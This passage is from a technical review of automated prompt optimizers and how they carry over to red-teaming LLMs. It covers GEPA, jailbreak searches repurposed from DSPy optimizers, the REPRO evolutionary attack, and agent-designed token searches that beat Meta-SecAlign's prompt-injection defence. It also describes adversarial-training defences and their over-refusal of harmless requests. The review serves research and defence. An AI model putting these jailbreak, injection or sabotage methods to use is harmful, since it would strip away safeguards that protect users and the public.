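4. Test: the program runs again on the same examples with the new prompt. If the score has improved, GEPA scores the prompt on the whole comparison set and adds it to the pool.

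When its budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison set.

Suppose the prompt is "Find the date in this letter", the reply is "3 May 2024", and, according to the feedback, the program required "2024-05-03". The reflecting model can add "Write dates as year-month-day" to the prompt in one step. An optimizer given only a score of zero would have to guess that the format was the problem.

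For selection, GEPA looks at each comparison task separately. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Dates | Names | Prices | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.53 |

A greedy search would keep revising A. GEPA drops C, which is not the best on any task, then picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, because A leads on two tasks and B on one. B may contain an instruction about prices that revising A would never produce. The remaining prompts form a Pareto front: for each one, no other prompt is at least as good on every task and better on some. An optional "merge" step combines successful candidates, as in crossover.

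On four tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for a greedy search that always revised the best prompt and 5.1 for a beam of four prompts. The beam did no better than the greedy search, probably because its four prompts resembled one another.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other prompt optimizers and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The table shows average scores on six tasks, including mathematics, answering questions from several documents and following instructions:

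| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO ran the program 24,000 times for each task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs, most of them to compare candidates. GRPO scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with 38% against GEPA's 32%. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3's AIME score from 27% to 20%, so an optimized prompt can unintentionally make performance worse. GEPA's merge step helped GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered Qwen3's average score.

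GEPA's prompts are usually readable advice. One began as a one-line request for a search query and grew into a page on how to find documents that an earlier search had missed. Readable prompts may also work for more than one model. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by optimizing prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

GEPA depends on the quality of its feedback. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* warns that if the metric returns only a number, the user gets "a much weaker version" of the optimizer. An attacker could also try to poison the feedback.

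### Turning the optimizers against a model

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with its reward reversed, to find instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems while still describing the task correctly. GEPA added harmless trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and the resulting prompt contained no request for harmful content. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, averaged over five runs. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving an answer.

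Searching for attacks is harder because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 20%. If a tester tries each once, the better prompt will look better only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). They will tie 44% of the time, and the worse prompt will look better 8% of the time. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, therefore ran each of 384 attacks 50 times. They showed an OPRO-style optimizer pairs of similar attacks with clearly different success rates, and asked it to improve the instructions given to the model that wrote the attacks. This worked better than using pairs that differed on a single try. GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on other models.

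Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, took MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA from DSPy and left the algorithms unchanged. They replaced the usual measure of success with a danger score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, gave 0 to a safe reply such as a clear refusal and 1 to detailed help with causing harm. In symbols, the search looked for

s* = argmax over s of the average of J(x, M(s, x)),

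where s is a system prompt, x is a harmful request, M(s, x) is the model's reply and J is the judge's score. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer of an application places before the user's messages.

The optimizers worked with 150 requests drawn equally from two public safety benchmarks. They began with a one-line instruction always to answer. The table gives the average danger score for each of the four target models, all from 2025:

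| Optimizer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

All three optimizers raised the score on all four models, which is direct evidence that replacing the score alone can repurpose a standard prompt optimizer. The search was also fairly small. SIMBA used batches of 16 requests and at most four steps. If its other settings were DSPy's defaults, it needed at most about 1,600 replies from each target model, nearly half of them for the final comparison. The search produces one system prompt for all the requests, whereas GCG usually runs a new search for each one.

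It is less certain how dangerous the optimized models became, partly because the same judge guided the search and graded the results. An optimizer can learn to produce text that a judge overrates, as happened when Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 replies by hand and agreed with the judge's scores, but 25 is a small sample for four models and three optimizers. They also do not report whether the final scores come from new requests or from those used in the search.

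An average danger score also doesn't give the attack success rate. Claude's 0.35 could mean that about a third of its replies were fully harmful and the rest safe, or that nearly all were borderline. Qwen's 0.79 is harder to dismiss, because it is well inside the range that the judge's instructions describe as practically useful help towards harm.

An attacker who controls the system prompt has a considerable advantage. People who use a chatbot through its website normally cannot change its system prompt, but developers who pay for direct access and anyone who runs an open-weight model can. The experiment therefore applies most directly to someone building a harmful application. It does not show that the optimizers would do as well if they could change only the user's message.

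The results are also weak evidence about which optimizer is best for attacks. Shamsi and colleagues write that GEPA came second to SIMBA on every model, but their table shows MIPROv2 ahead of GEPA on Llama and Qwen. They ran GEPA on its "light" setting and MIPROv2 on "medium", and used one random seed throughout. They also describe the objective as a number, and if GEPA received no written feedback with it, the experiment tested the weaker version that DSPy warns about.

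### REPRO: an optimizer built for attacks

Other researchers have adapted parts of these optimizers. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) have a language model write whole red-teaming programs. REPRO, which Alotaibi and Ahmed published in October 2026, keeps its program fixed and combines evolutionary search with GEPA's idea of reflection. It has access only to the target's replies. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, writes most of the attacks.

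REPRO starts with a population of 24 prompts. It sends them to the target model, and a judge scores the replies. The Mistral model then revises promising prompts based on what went wrong and combines the strengths of two or three parents. It also critiques its own drafts and discards the weakest before querying the target. The three best prompts survive unchanged, so each later generation needs 21 new queries. If progress stalls, the program restarts with more variety.

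REPRO chooses what kind of revision to try next by giving each kind a weight based on its past success, its relevance to the latest failure and a bonus that is larger for kinds it has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to √(ln N / n), where N is the total number of revisions and n is the number of this kind. After 100 revisions, the square root is 1.07 for a kind tried 4 times and 0.30 for one tried 50 times. This is a standard way to balance options that have worked before against rarely tried ones in the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

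Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the search succeeded on every request they gave it against 36 models from 11 families. They kept query records for 211 of the requests, on five of the models. Those requests took a median of 24 queries, an average of 161, and a maximum of 5,589.

A median of 24 means that more than half the requests needed only the starting population, so no evolution took place for them. In most runs, up to eight of those 24 prompts came from attacks that had worked on earlier requests, and the library of revision methods also grew from one target to the next. The low median therefore shows how few attempts an attack can take for someone with a collection of earlier successes, but it is weak evidence of how well evolutionary search works from scratch.

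A separate test without this head start shows more clearly what the search contributes. With a limit of 100 generations, REPRO succeeded on 50 of 50 requests against GPT-4o-mini and 49 of 50 against Llama 3.3 70B. Without crossover, it succeeded on 45 against each model, and with revision methods chosen at random, on 44 and 45. Removing the component that classifies refusals had no clear effect. The differences were small and came from a single run, and none was individually statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the weakest version succeeded on 88% of requests, so most of the success does not depend on any one of these refinements. REPRO can also use Pareto selection to balance success against other goals, such as short prompts, but the experiments measured only success.

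The 100% success rate depends heavily on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the search stops as soon as this judge accepts a reply, and that the same verdict counts as a success in the results. A longer search gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%, after 24 failures and more than 99% after 500.

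To check REPRO's judge, Qwen3, Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 regrade 365 of the replies. They write that GPT-4 was more lenient in 54 of the 60 disagreements, which would make their results conservative. Their table, as labelled, shows the opposite. Qwen3 accepted 54 replies that GPT-4 rejected, and only 6 disagreements went the other way. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the 237 replies that Qwen3 accepted. Alotaibi and Ahmed also graded successful attacks with the instructions of two public benchmarks and found no false successes, but they did not use the benchmarks' own graders. They say the most valuable next step would be to have an independent judge and human readers check a sample.

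Alotaibi and Ahmed copied the results for competing methods from other papers, which used different judges, query limits and versions of the target models. PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt, is designed to allow about 20 queries per request, whereas REPRO could continue for thousands. They therefore call their results a catalogue rather than a ranking. The random search that uses token probabilities scored 100% in its own paper but between 78% and 93% on a different benchmark with a stricter judge, which shows how much such differences can matter.

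## How well optimizers carry over from one task to another

Shamsi and colleagues used three prompt optimizers to attack chatbots by changing only the score. However, an algorithm that runs on a new task may still perform badly on it. Ben-Tov and Sharif make the stronger claim that discrete optimizers "solve an identical algorithmic problem" across domains. If so, the optimizers that do best on one task should also do best on others, and an improvement made for one task should help with others.

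### Fourteen optimizers under equal conditions

Ben-Tov and Sharif had 14 optimizers search for a 20-token suffix with the lowest token-forcing loss for a harmful request. They used four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, 15 requests and three random seeds, so each optimizer had 180 runs. Each run could use 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), roughly what one original GCG run used. For each combination of model, request and seed, they ranked the optimizers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

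| Optimizer | Mean rank | Candidates per step | Relation to GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL | about 3 | 128 | Small changes to how GCG samples candidates |
| MAC | about 3.5 | 256 | GCG with momentum |
| GCG | about 4.5 | 512 | The original |
| RAL | about 5 | 32 | PAL with random numbers instead of the gradient |

HotFlip, which never tests its candidates, came last by a wide margin. PEZ, GBDA and two beam searches that write the suffix one token at a time also trailed. The beam searches stop by design after using less than a tenth of the budget, which partly explains their low rank.

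Some of these gaps could be due to chance. For k optimizers and N runs, two mean ranks differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds the critical difference:

CD = q × √( k(k + 1) / 6N ).

For 14 optimizers and the usual 5% threshold, q is about 3.35, which gives a critical difference of 1.48 with 180 runs. PAL's lead over GCG is just large enough to be significant, but MAC's lead over GCG and GCG's lead over RAL are too small. The formula assumes the runs are independent, but they reuse the same 15 requests, so PAL's advantage is less certain than the test implies.

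RAL matched GCG even though it uses no gradients, but it tests 32 candidates per step and GCG tests 512, so RAL can take about 16 times as many steps on the same budget. Comparing RAL with PAL is more informative because they differ mainly in whether they use gradients. PAL ranks about two places higher, which suggests that gradients help, but the number of candidates tested per step may matter as much. Ben-Tov and Sharif also conclude that these optimizers are sensitive to their settings.

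To check whether low loss meant successful attacks, they ranked the optimizers again by how harmful a judge model found the replies. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an optimizer's two positions and n is the number of optimizers. With 14 optimizers, a correlation of 0.90 means that they typically moved by just under two places. The ranking by loss was also much the same with a tenth of the computing budget (0.91), but less so with a thirtieth (0.58), where the beam searches did relatively well because they make most of their progress early.

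### From chatbots to search engines

Ben-Tov and Sharif then repeated the comparison on an attack against embedding-based search, which involves no replies or refusals. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the search engine returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Each optimizer searched for 30 tokens that, added to a misleading passage, would bring its vector closer to the average vector of many queries on one subject. Each optimizer ran 96 times, once for every combination of four embedding models, eight subjects and three seeds, and kept its settings from the jailbreak test.

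PAL again came first with a mean rank of 2.31, followed by MAC with 2.48 and GCG with 3.14. With fewer runs, the critical difference rises to 2.03, so these three are statistically tied. The correlation between the jailbreak and search rankings was 0.94, so optimizers typically moved by about 1.4 places between the two. Part of that agreement comes from methods such as HotFlip that are weak everywhere. Even so, PAL and MAC were among the top three on every embedding model, and a lower loss was again associated with more successful attacks.

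Ben-Tov and Sharif also added MAC's momentum to PAL's settings, and the resulting optimizer carried over too. It had the best mean rank in both comparisons, though its lead was small enough to be due to chance. They also successfully used a random search written for jailbreaks to plant passages in the results of a search system built on a commercial embedding service. They note that earlier attacks on search engines had mostly used weaker optimizers than jailbreaks did, and they blame this on code written for a single purpose.

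### Tests on harmless tasks

Both of these comparisons involve attacks, so they can't show whether improvements carry over between helpful and hostile uses. *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) tests several optimizers on text classification and on forcing a model to produce chosen text. It also introduces SGCG, which combines the two main gradient-based approaches. Like GBDA, SGCG keeps adjustable probabilities for the tokens at each position. At each step, it updates one position using the gradient, draws a token and tests the new prompt. As in a greedy search, it keeps the change only if the loss is lower than that of the other recent candidates.

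The classification task was to find a 20-token prompt that helped a model sort reviews by sentiment or texts by topic, using 16 training examples per class. In the other task, the prompt had to make the model write random tokens, or an irrelevant sentence, instead of the label. Wang and colleagues call this an attack, although the forced text was harmless. The table gives the average accuracy on six classification datasets and the loss when forcing three random tokens:

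| Method | Accuracy, GPT-2 Large | Accuracy, OPT-350M | Forcing loss, Vicuna | Forcing loss, Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection after every step | 72.8% | 72.8% | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| GCG | 80.7% | 79.5% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| SGCG | 81.8% | 79.4% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

GCG, which was built for jailbreaks, was clearly better than simple projection at both tasks, which is direct evidence that an attack algorithm can be a good prompt tuner. SGCG's improvement on GCG carried over less well. SGCG had a lower loss than GCG in five of six forcing tests, but on classification it was about one point better on GPT-2 Large and no better on OPT-350M. Wang and colleagues used different models for the two tasks, so the difference may come partly from the models.

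A classification prompt tuned on a few examples must also work on new ones, so a search that lowers the training loss further can make the prompt worse. When Wang and colleagues removed SGCG's greedy rule on OPT-350M, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on one set of film reviews but rose from 71.9% to 74.4% on another. They attribute the rise to less overfitting. An attacker faces the same risk only when a suffix has to work on many requests.

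A method for making GCG faster also sped up harmless prompt tuning. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, use a small, cheap model to reject most candidates before the large model sees them. At each step, the small model scores all 512 candidates and the large model scores 32 of them. The program measures how well the two models agree on those 32, as a number α between 0 and 1. It then lets the large model test only the small model's favourites, and the number of these is

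(1 − α) × 512 / 8.

With the average agreement of 0.45, this is about 35 candidates. The large model therefore scores about 67 candidates instead of 512.

This made each step of GCG 3.5 times as fast on Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to AutoPrompt, which ran 1.8 times as fast on sentiment and entailment tasks and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. They also tried it on APE, in which a language model drafts instructions and the program keeps those that score best. APE ran 1.8 to 3 times as fast on three sets of questions, and accuracy rose or fell by about one point. The method works for all three because they spend most of their time scoring candidates.

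### Image prompts and the order of PEZ and GCG

GCG was far better than PEZ at jailbreaks, but the ranking appears to reverse in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, where PEZ was better at finding prompts that reproduce a given image. The experiment generated ten images from each of 100 prompts. The optimizers searched for the text with the highest CLIP score for those images, and an image generator then made new images from the recovered prompts.

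PEZ's prompts produced images closer to the originals than GCG's did, although both methods ran for 3,000 steps and GCG used far more computation per step. But GCG's prompts had slightly higher CLIP scores, so GCG was still better at optimizing the objective it was given.

The CLIP score was a poor guide to image similarity for the other methods too. Every optimizer found prompts with higher CLIP scores than an ordinary image captioner's, yet the captioner's prompts produced images about as close to the originals as PEZ's did. PRISM, in which a vision-language model revises a prompt after comparing the results, produced the closest images. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* suggests that GCG may rely too heavily on a few keywords that strongly affect the score, which leaves room for irrelevant tokens, while PEZ's prompts stay closer to the subject.

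Another of its results matches the jailbreak benchmark. GCG did no better than a random search that tested the same number of candidates, and both made most of their improvement within about 25 steps. So GCG's gradients are of limited value on a harmless task too.

### Improving optimizers on random strings

Researchers can use random strings to improve an optimizer without pursuing a useful or harmful goal. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a library of 33 published methods and their results, and asked them to write a better method. An agent read the earlier code, wrote a new search algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, looked at the result and tried again. The agent wrote only the algorithm, which then searched for the suffixes.

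The algorithm had to find 15 tokens that would make a model write 10 randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method usually has to search well to succeed. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments, moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B as progress stalled. For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the settings of 25 earlier methods with a standard tuning program, using 100 trials for each.

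The table gives the average loss per token on new random strings. The agents never used the last two models during development.

| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | Best earlier method, tuned | One of the two best new methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
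| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The new method did best on average and kept its advantage on both models that the agent hadn't used in its experiments. But it did slightly worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had used that model in 44 experiments.

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the new methods on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. The test used 50 ordinary instructions, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote one fixed, harmless word instead of following them. The best new methods succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. Nobody had adjusted the new methods for this model or for prompt injection.

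This is strong evidence that general work on token search can improve attacks, because neither the task nor the models used for development were related to the defence. However, the test gave the optimizers access to the model's gradients and fed the triggers to the model as token IDs. Some triggers might be tokenized differently if an attacker entered them as text, so the 100% may overstate how well the attack would work through an ordinary interface.

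The agents depended heavily on earlier research. With the full library, Claude's best loss on the Qwen training strings was 0.12, or a typical probability of about 0.89 for each target token. When it started with only GCG, its best loss was 2.12, or a probability of about 0.12. It still had internet access then, and it found and used Zhao and colleagues' speed-up. GPT-5.5, which mostly adjusted GCG's settings, reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it.

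Most progress came from combining published ideas and tuning their settings. The strongest line of methods combined ADC, Hu and colleagues' method of gradually tightening mixtures of tokens, with a technique from a GCG variant that weakens the gradient through each layer's normalization step, so that more of the signal comes by the direct path around the layer. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. New ideas were rare, and most were ways of getting a stuck search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random.

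ADC on its own did no better than GCG in these tests, with an average loss of 4.47, so its value was easy to miss. Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 optimizers didn't include ADC, so the low ranks of PEZ and GBDA there are weak evidence against continuous relaxation in general.

A method GPT-5.5 devised had a loss of 0.04 on new strings, the lowest of any agent's methods, but did worse than the best tuned earlier method on Meta-SecAlign. The suffix was longer than the target, so the method could start the search with a copy of the target inside the suffix. This improved the starting text but not the search, so the gain did not carry over to Meta-SecAlign.

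### What does not carry over

Testing on random strings can also make a good attack method look bad. To compare the search algorithms alone, Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the parts that earlier methods had added specifically for jailbreaks. COLD-Attack then had the highest average loss in their results, 17.8, although it had nearly matched GCG's success in jailbreak tests by Guo, Yu and colleagues. Much of COLD-Attack's success on jailbreaks probably came from the removed parts, including its fluency term.

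*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed target text with an objective based on the replies a model actually gives. Each step took about nine times as long as a GCG step, but the method still produced more successful attacks in the same amount of time. Panfilov and colleagues replaced the judge that scored replies with a count of matching tokens, and on random strings this version had an average loss of about 16, among the worst results. Scoring whole replies is useful when many different replies would count as a success, but it gives little guidance when only one exact string will do.

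Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the effect of such task-specific choices in a second study. They kept the optimizer fixed and tested eight changes from earlier research, one at a time, on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They found each suffix using a single request, then measured how well it worked on 100 new ones.

Changing the loss did not consistently improve results. Target text that suited the model better raised the median score by more than half, and a hand-written starting point more than doubled it, though with much more variation between runs. A hand-written template did best, scoring 72% even with a meaningless suffix that scored 2% without the template. Searching for a better suffix within the template added at most about six points.

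For that model and those requests, a better optimizer borrowed from prompt tuning would have made little difference, because the template accounted for most of the attack's success. The template was also specific to jailbreaks and would not help recover an image prompt or classify reviews. Search matters more where hand-written text fails, as shown by the difference between earlier and new methods on Meta-SecAlign. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) also found that a better starting point alone could substantially strengthen GCG against defended models.

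The same change can have different effects even within jailbreaking. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized a suffix on one request, two of the changes to the loss slightly lowered the median score. When they optimized on ten requests at once, the same two changes raised it by about half, so testing only on single requests would have led them to reject both.

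## Defences that use the same search

The algorithms that find jailbreaks can also find text that protects a model, if the target is a refusal instead of a compliant reply. They can also generate attacks for training the model. Either way, the defender has to prepare for attackers who choose their text after seeing the defence, so the search for attacks has to run inside the search for a defence.

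### The min-max problem

*MixAT* (2025), a paper on training models to resist jailbreaks, states the problem for a model's weights. Written for any defence d, it is

d* = argmin over d of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x̂ ∈ N(x) of L(M_d(x̂), y) ].

Here M_d is the model with defence d, x is a request and y is the reply the defender wants. N(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could submit, such as x with any 20-token suffix. The inner search looks for the version that does the most damage, and the outer search looks for the defence that minimizes this damage.

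Suppose a model should always answer in English, and attackers add text to make it answer in German. The table gives the defender's loss for two defences:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Defence B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Defence A is better on average, but defence B is the min-max choice because an attacker who can pick any of the three attacks would use attack 3. If the defender's search never finds attack 3, A's worst loss appears to be 0.1, so the defender chooses A. An inner search can underestimate the worst case but can't overestimate it, since a better attack may always exist. Better optimizers therefore help defenders directly, provided they have the resources to run them while designing the defence.

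### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied this to prompts. Their method, RPO, looks for 20 protective tokens that the operator places after every user message, as part of the system prompt. It alternates between two steps:

1. Attack: the program adds the current protective tokens to each of 25 harmful requests and tries three kinds of jailbreak. These are a GCG suffix, a rewording by PAIR (the method in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt) and hand-written prompts. It generates the first two afresh against the current tokens, then selects the jailbreak with the lowest loss for the attacker.
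2. Defence: the program swaps a protective token much as GCG does, testing 64 candidates. The loss is −log p(refusal | attacked request), added up over all the requests.

The search runs for 500 steps and selects new attacks every 50. Finding the protective tokens took about one-eighth as much computation as finding a GCG suffix. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing tendency to refuse harmful requests.

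The tokens were optimized on Llama 2 and tested on six models. GCG's success rate fell from as much as 58% to 0% on all six. PAIR's fell from 82% to 16% on Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4. The hand-written prompts still worked on Vicuna 70% of the time, down from 79%. On a broader set of six attacks, four of which the search had never used, the average success rate fell from 48% to 30% on Vicuna but only from 19% to 16% on GPT-4. The tokens reduced usefulness slightly, with Vicuna's score on a conversation test falling from 6.57 to 5.96 out of 10 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20.

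Later tests of RPO were much less favourable. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated it on 98% of HarmBench requests with reinforcement learning and on 96% with a gradient-based search. *MixAT* tested the published defence on Llama 3 8B with 40 harmful requests. At least one of its attacks succeeded for 100% of the requests with RPO and 90% without it. RPO also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 60.8% to 54.6%.

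Zhou and colleagues tested RPO against attackers who knew the protective tokens, and it still blocked most attacks. GCG succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna and PAIR 20%. But RPO's training used the same kinds of attack. It included three kinds of jailbreak, two of them refreshed every 50 steps, which is a poor approximation of the worst input an attacker can find.

### Training on optimized triggers

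Adversarial training changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Running a full GCG search for every training example would be far too slow, so *HarmBench* (2024) introduces R2D2, a method that spreads the search over the whole training run. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each round it picks eight, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model. A round therefore takes 40 search steps, compared with 4,000 if each of the eight prompts received GCG's usual 500. R2D2 regularly replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

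The training loss has three parts:

loss = log p(harmful reply | x̂) − log p(refusal | x̂) − log p(good reply | ordinary request).

Minimizing the training loss makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely, and the last term is meant to keep the model useful. GCG succeeded against the trained 7-billion-parameter model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. The defence was less effective against attacks that didn't resemble GCG.

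*MixAT* later measured how much usefulness this cost. The table shows results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 40 harmful requests and on 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones:

| Training | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 85% | 100% | 99% | none |
| R2D2 | 0% | 78% | 34% | $192 |
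| Embedding attacks only | 13% | 68% | 50% | $20 |
| MixAT | 13% | 15% | 74% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 3% | 8% | 56% | $80 |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but persuasive rewordings of harmful requests still worked 65% of the time, and the model refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these refusals.

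The method in the third row uses continuous relaxation, which takes less compute. During training, the attacker adds a small adjustable vector δ to the embeddings, so each step needs only ordinary gradient descent. The defender does not have to convert the result back to tokens, which avoids the projection gap. However, these vectors match no real text, and training on them may not protect against real attacks.

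*MixAT* therefore rewords the request first and adds the vector to the reworded version:

N(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, and the length of δ is at most ε }.

This gave the best balance on Zephyr. On three other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the trained versions answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless requests, so excessive refusal remained a serious problem. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 25% to 52.5% when the experimenters generated all the attacks in advance against the original Llama 3 8B, instead of refreshing them during training.

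### How Meta-SecAlign learns to ignore injections

Meta-SecAlign, the model that the optimizers from *Claudini* defeated every time, was trained without optimized triggers. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, took ordinary instructions with accompanying data and inserted a second instruction into the data. For example, the user might ask for a French translation of a note that contains the inserted sentence "Name three rivers." For training, the original model generates a preferred reply, which translates the note without the inserted sentence, and a rejected reply, which lists three rivers. A separate message type marks the note as untrusted.

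The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ( β [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] ), where r(y) = log( p(y | x̂) / p₀(y | x̂) ).

Here x̂ is the input with the injection, p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the model favours the preferred reply more than the original model did. Dividing by p₀ discourages the model in training from drifting too far from the original, and β sets how strongly.

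Chen and colleagues found that the position of injections in the training data had a large effect on usefulness. When they always put the injection at the end of the data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, even when this was the user's own request. It completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test for models that use tools. Putting about half the injections at the beginning raised this to 84.5%. The model lost at most 2.7 percentage points compared with the original on any of eight usefulness tests.

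The defence cut the success rate of fixed injections on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%. It was much weaker against optimized injections. On a different test, GCG's success rate fell from 98.1% to 47.1%, and Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate on AgentDojo with an evolutionary search.

*SecAlign* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, suggested optimizing the injections at every training step. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, did this with an adapted version of PAIR. For each training example, a language model proposes eight injections per round, a judge scores the current model's replies, and the best injection becomes the starting point for the next round. This gives 240 injections after 30 rounds.

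They rejected gradient-based search as too slow, at about one GPU-minute per example, which would be about 320 GPU-hours for their 19,157 examples. But their whole training run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 288 GPU-hours, and they also paid for the commercial models that wrote and judged the injections, so the difference is smaller than they imply.

They also changed the loss. DPO compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the injected text, which is exactly the behaviour that needs to change. SecPO compares it with the original model's behaviour on the clean text:

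r(y) = log( p(y | x̂) / p₀(y | x) ).

Suppose the original model gives the translation a probability of 0.9 and the list of rivers 0.001 when the note is clean, but 0.1 and 0.8 when the note contains the injection. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so under DPO the difference between the two r values is 0 and the example gets a weight of 0.5. Under SecPO, with the paper's β of 0.1, the weight is 0.71. If the injection had no effect on the original model, the two weights would be equal. SecPO therefore gives more weight to the examples where the injection worked.

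The table shows how often an evolutionary attack not used in training succeeded at least once in 800 attempts. Usefulness is an average over six tests.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attack / usefulness | Qwen3.6 27B: attack / usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% / 46.9% | 100% / 88.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% / 47.3% | 93.7% / 88.4% |
| With optimized injections | 29.2% / 47.1% | 60.9% / 88.5% |
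| With the new loss as well | 12.3% / 47.5% | 13.3% / 89.1% |

These are large gains with no visible loss of usefulness. The larger model trained on injections the search had found against the smaller one, so other developers can reuse the published set without repeating the search. The gains also carried over to tasks with tools, where the same kind of attack succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign.

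Attackers had no access to gradients in the main tests, unlike in the *Claudini* test, but Chen and colleagues also report some improvement against GCG. They don't consider prompt injection solved. The attacks that still work tend to present the unwanted action as a necessary part of the user's task.

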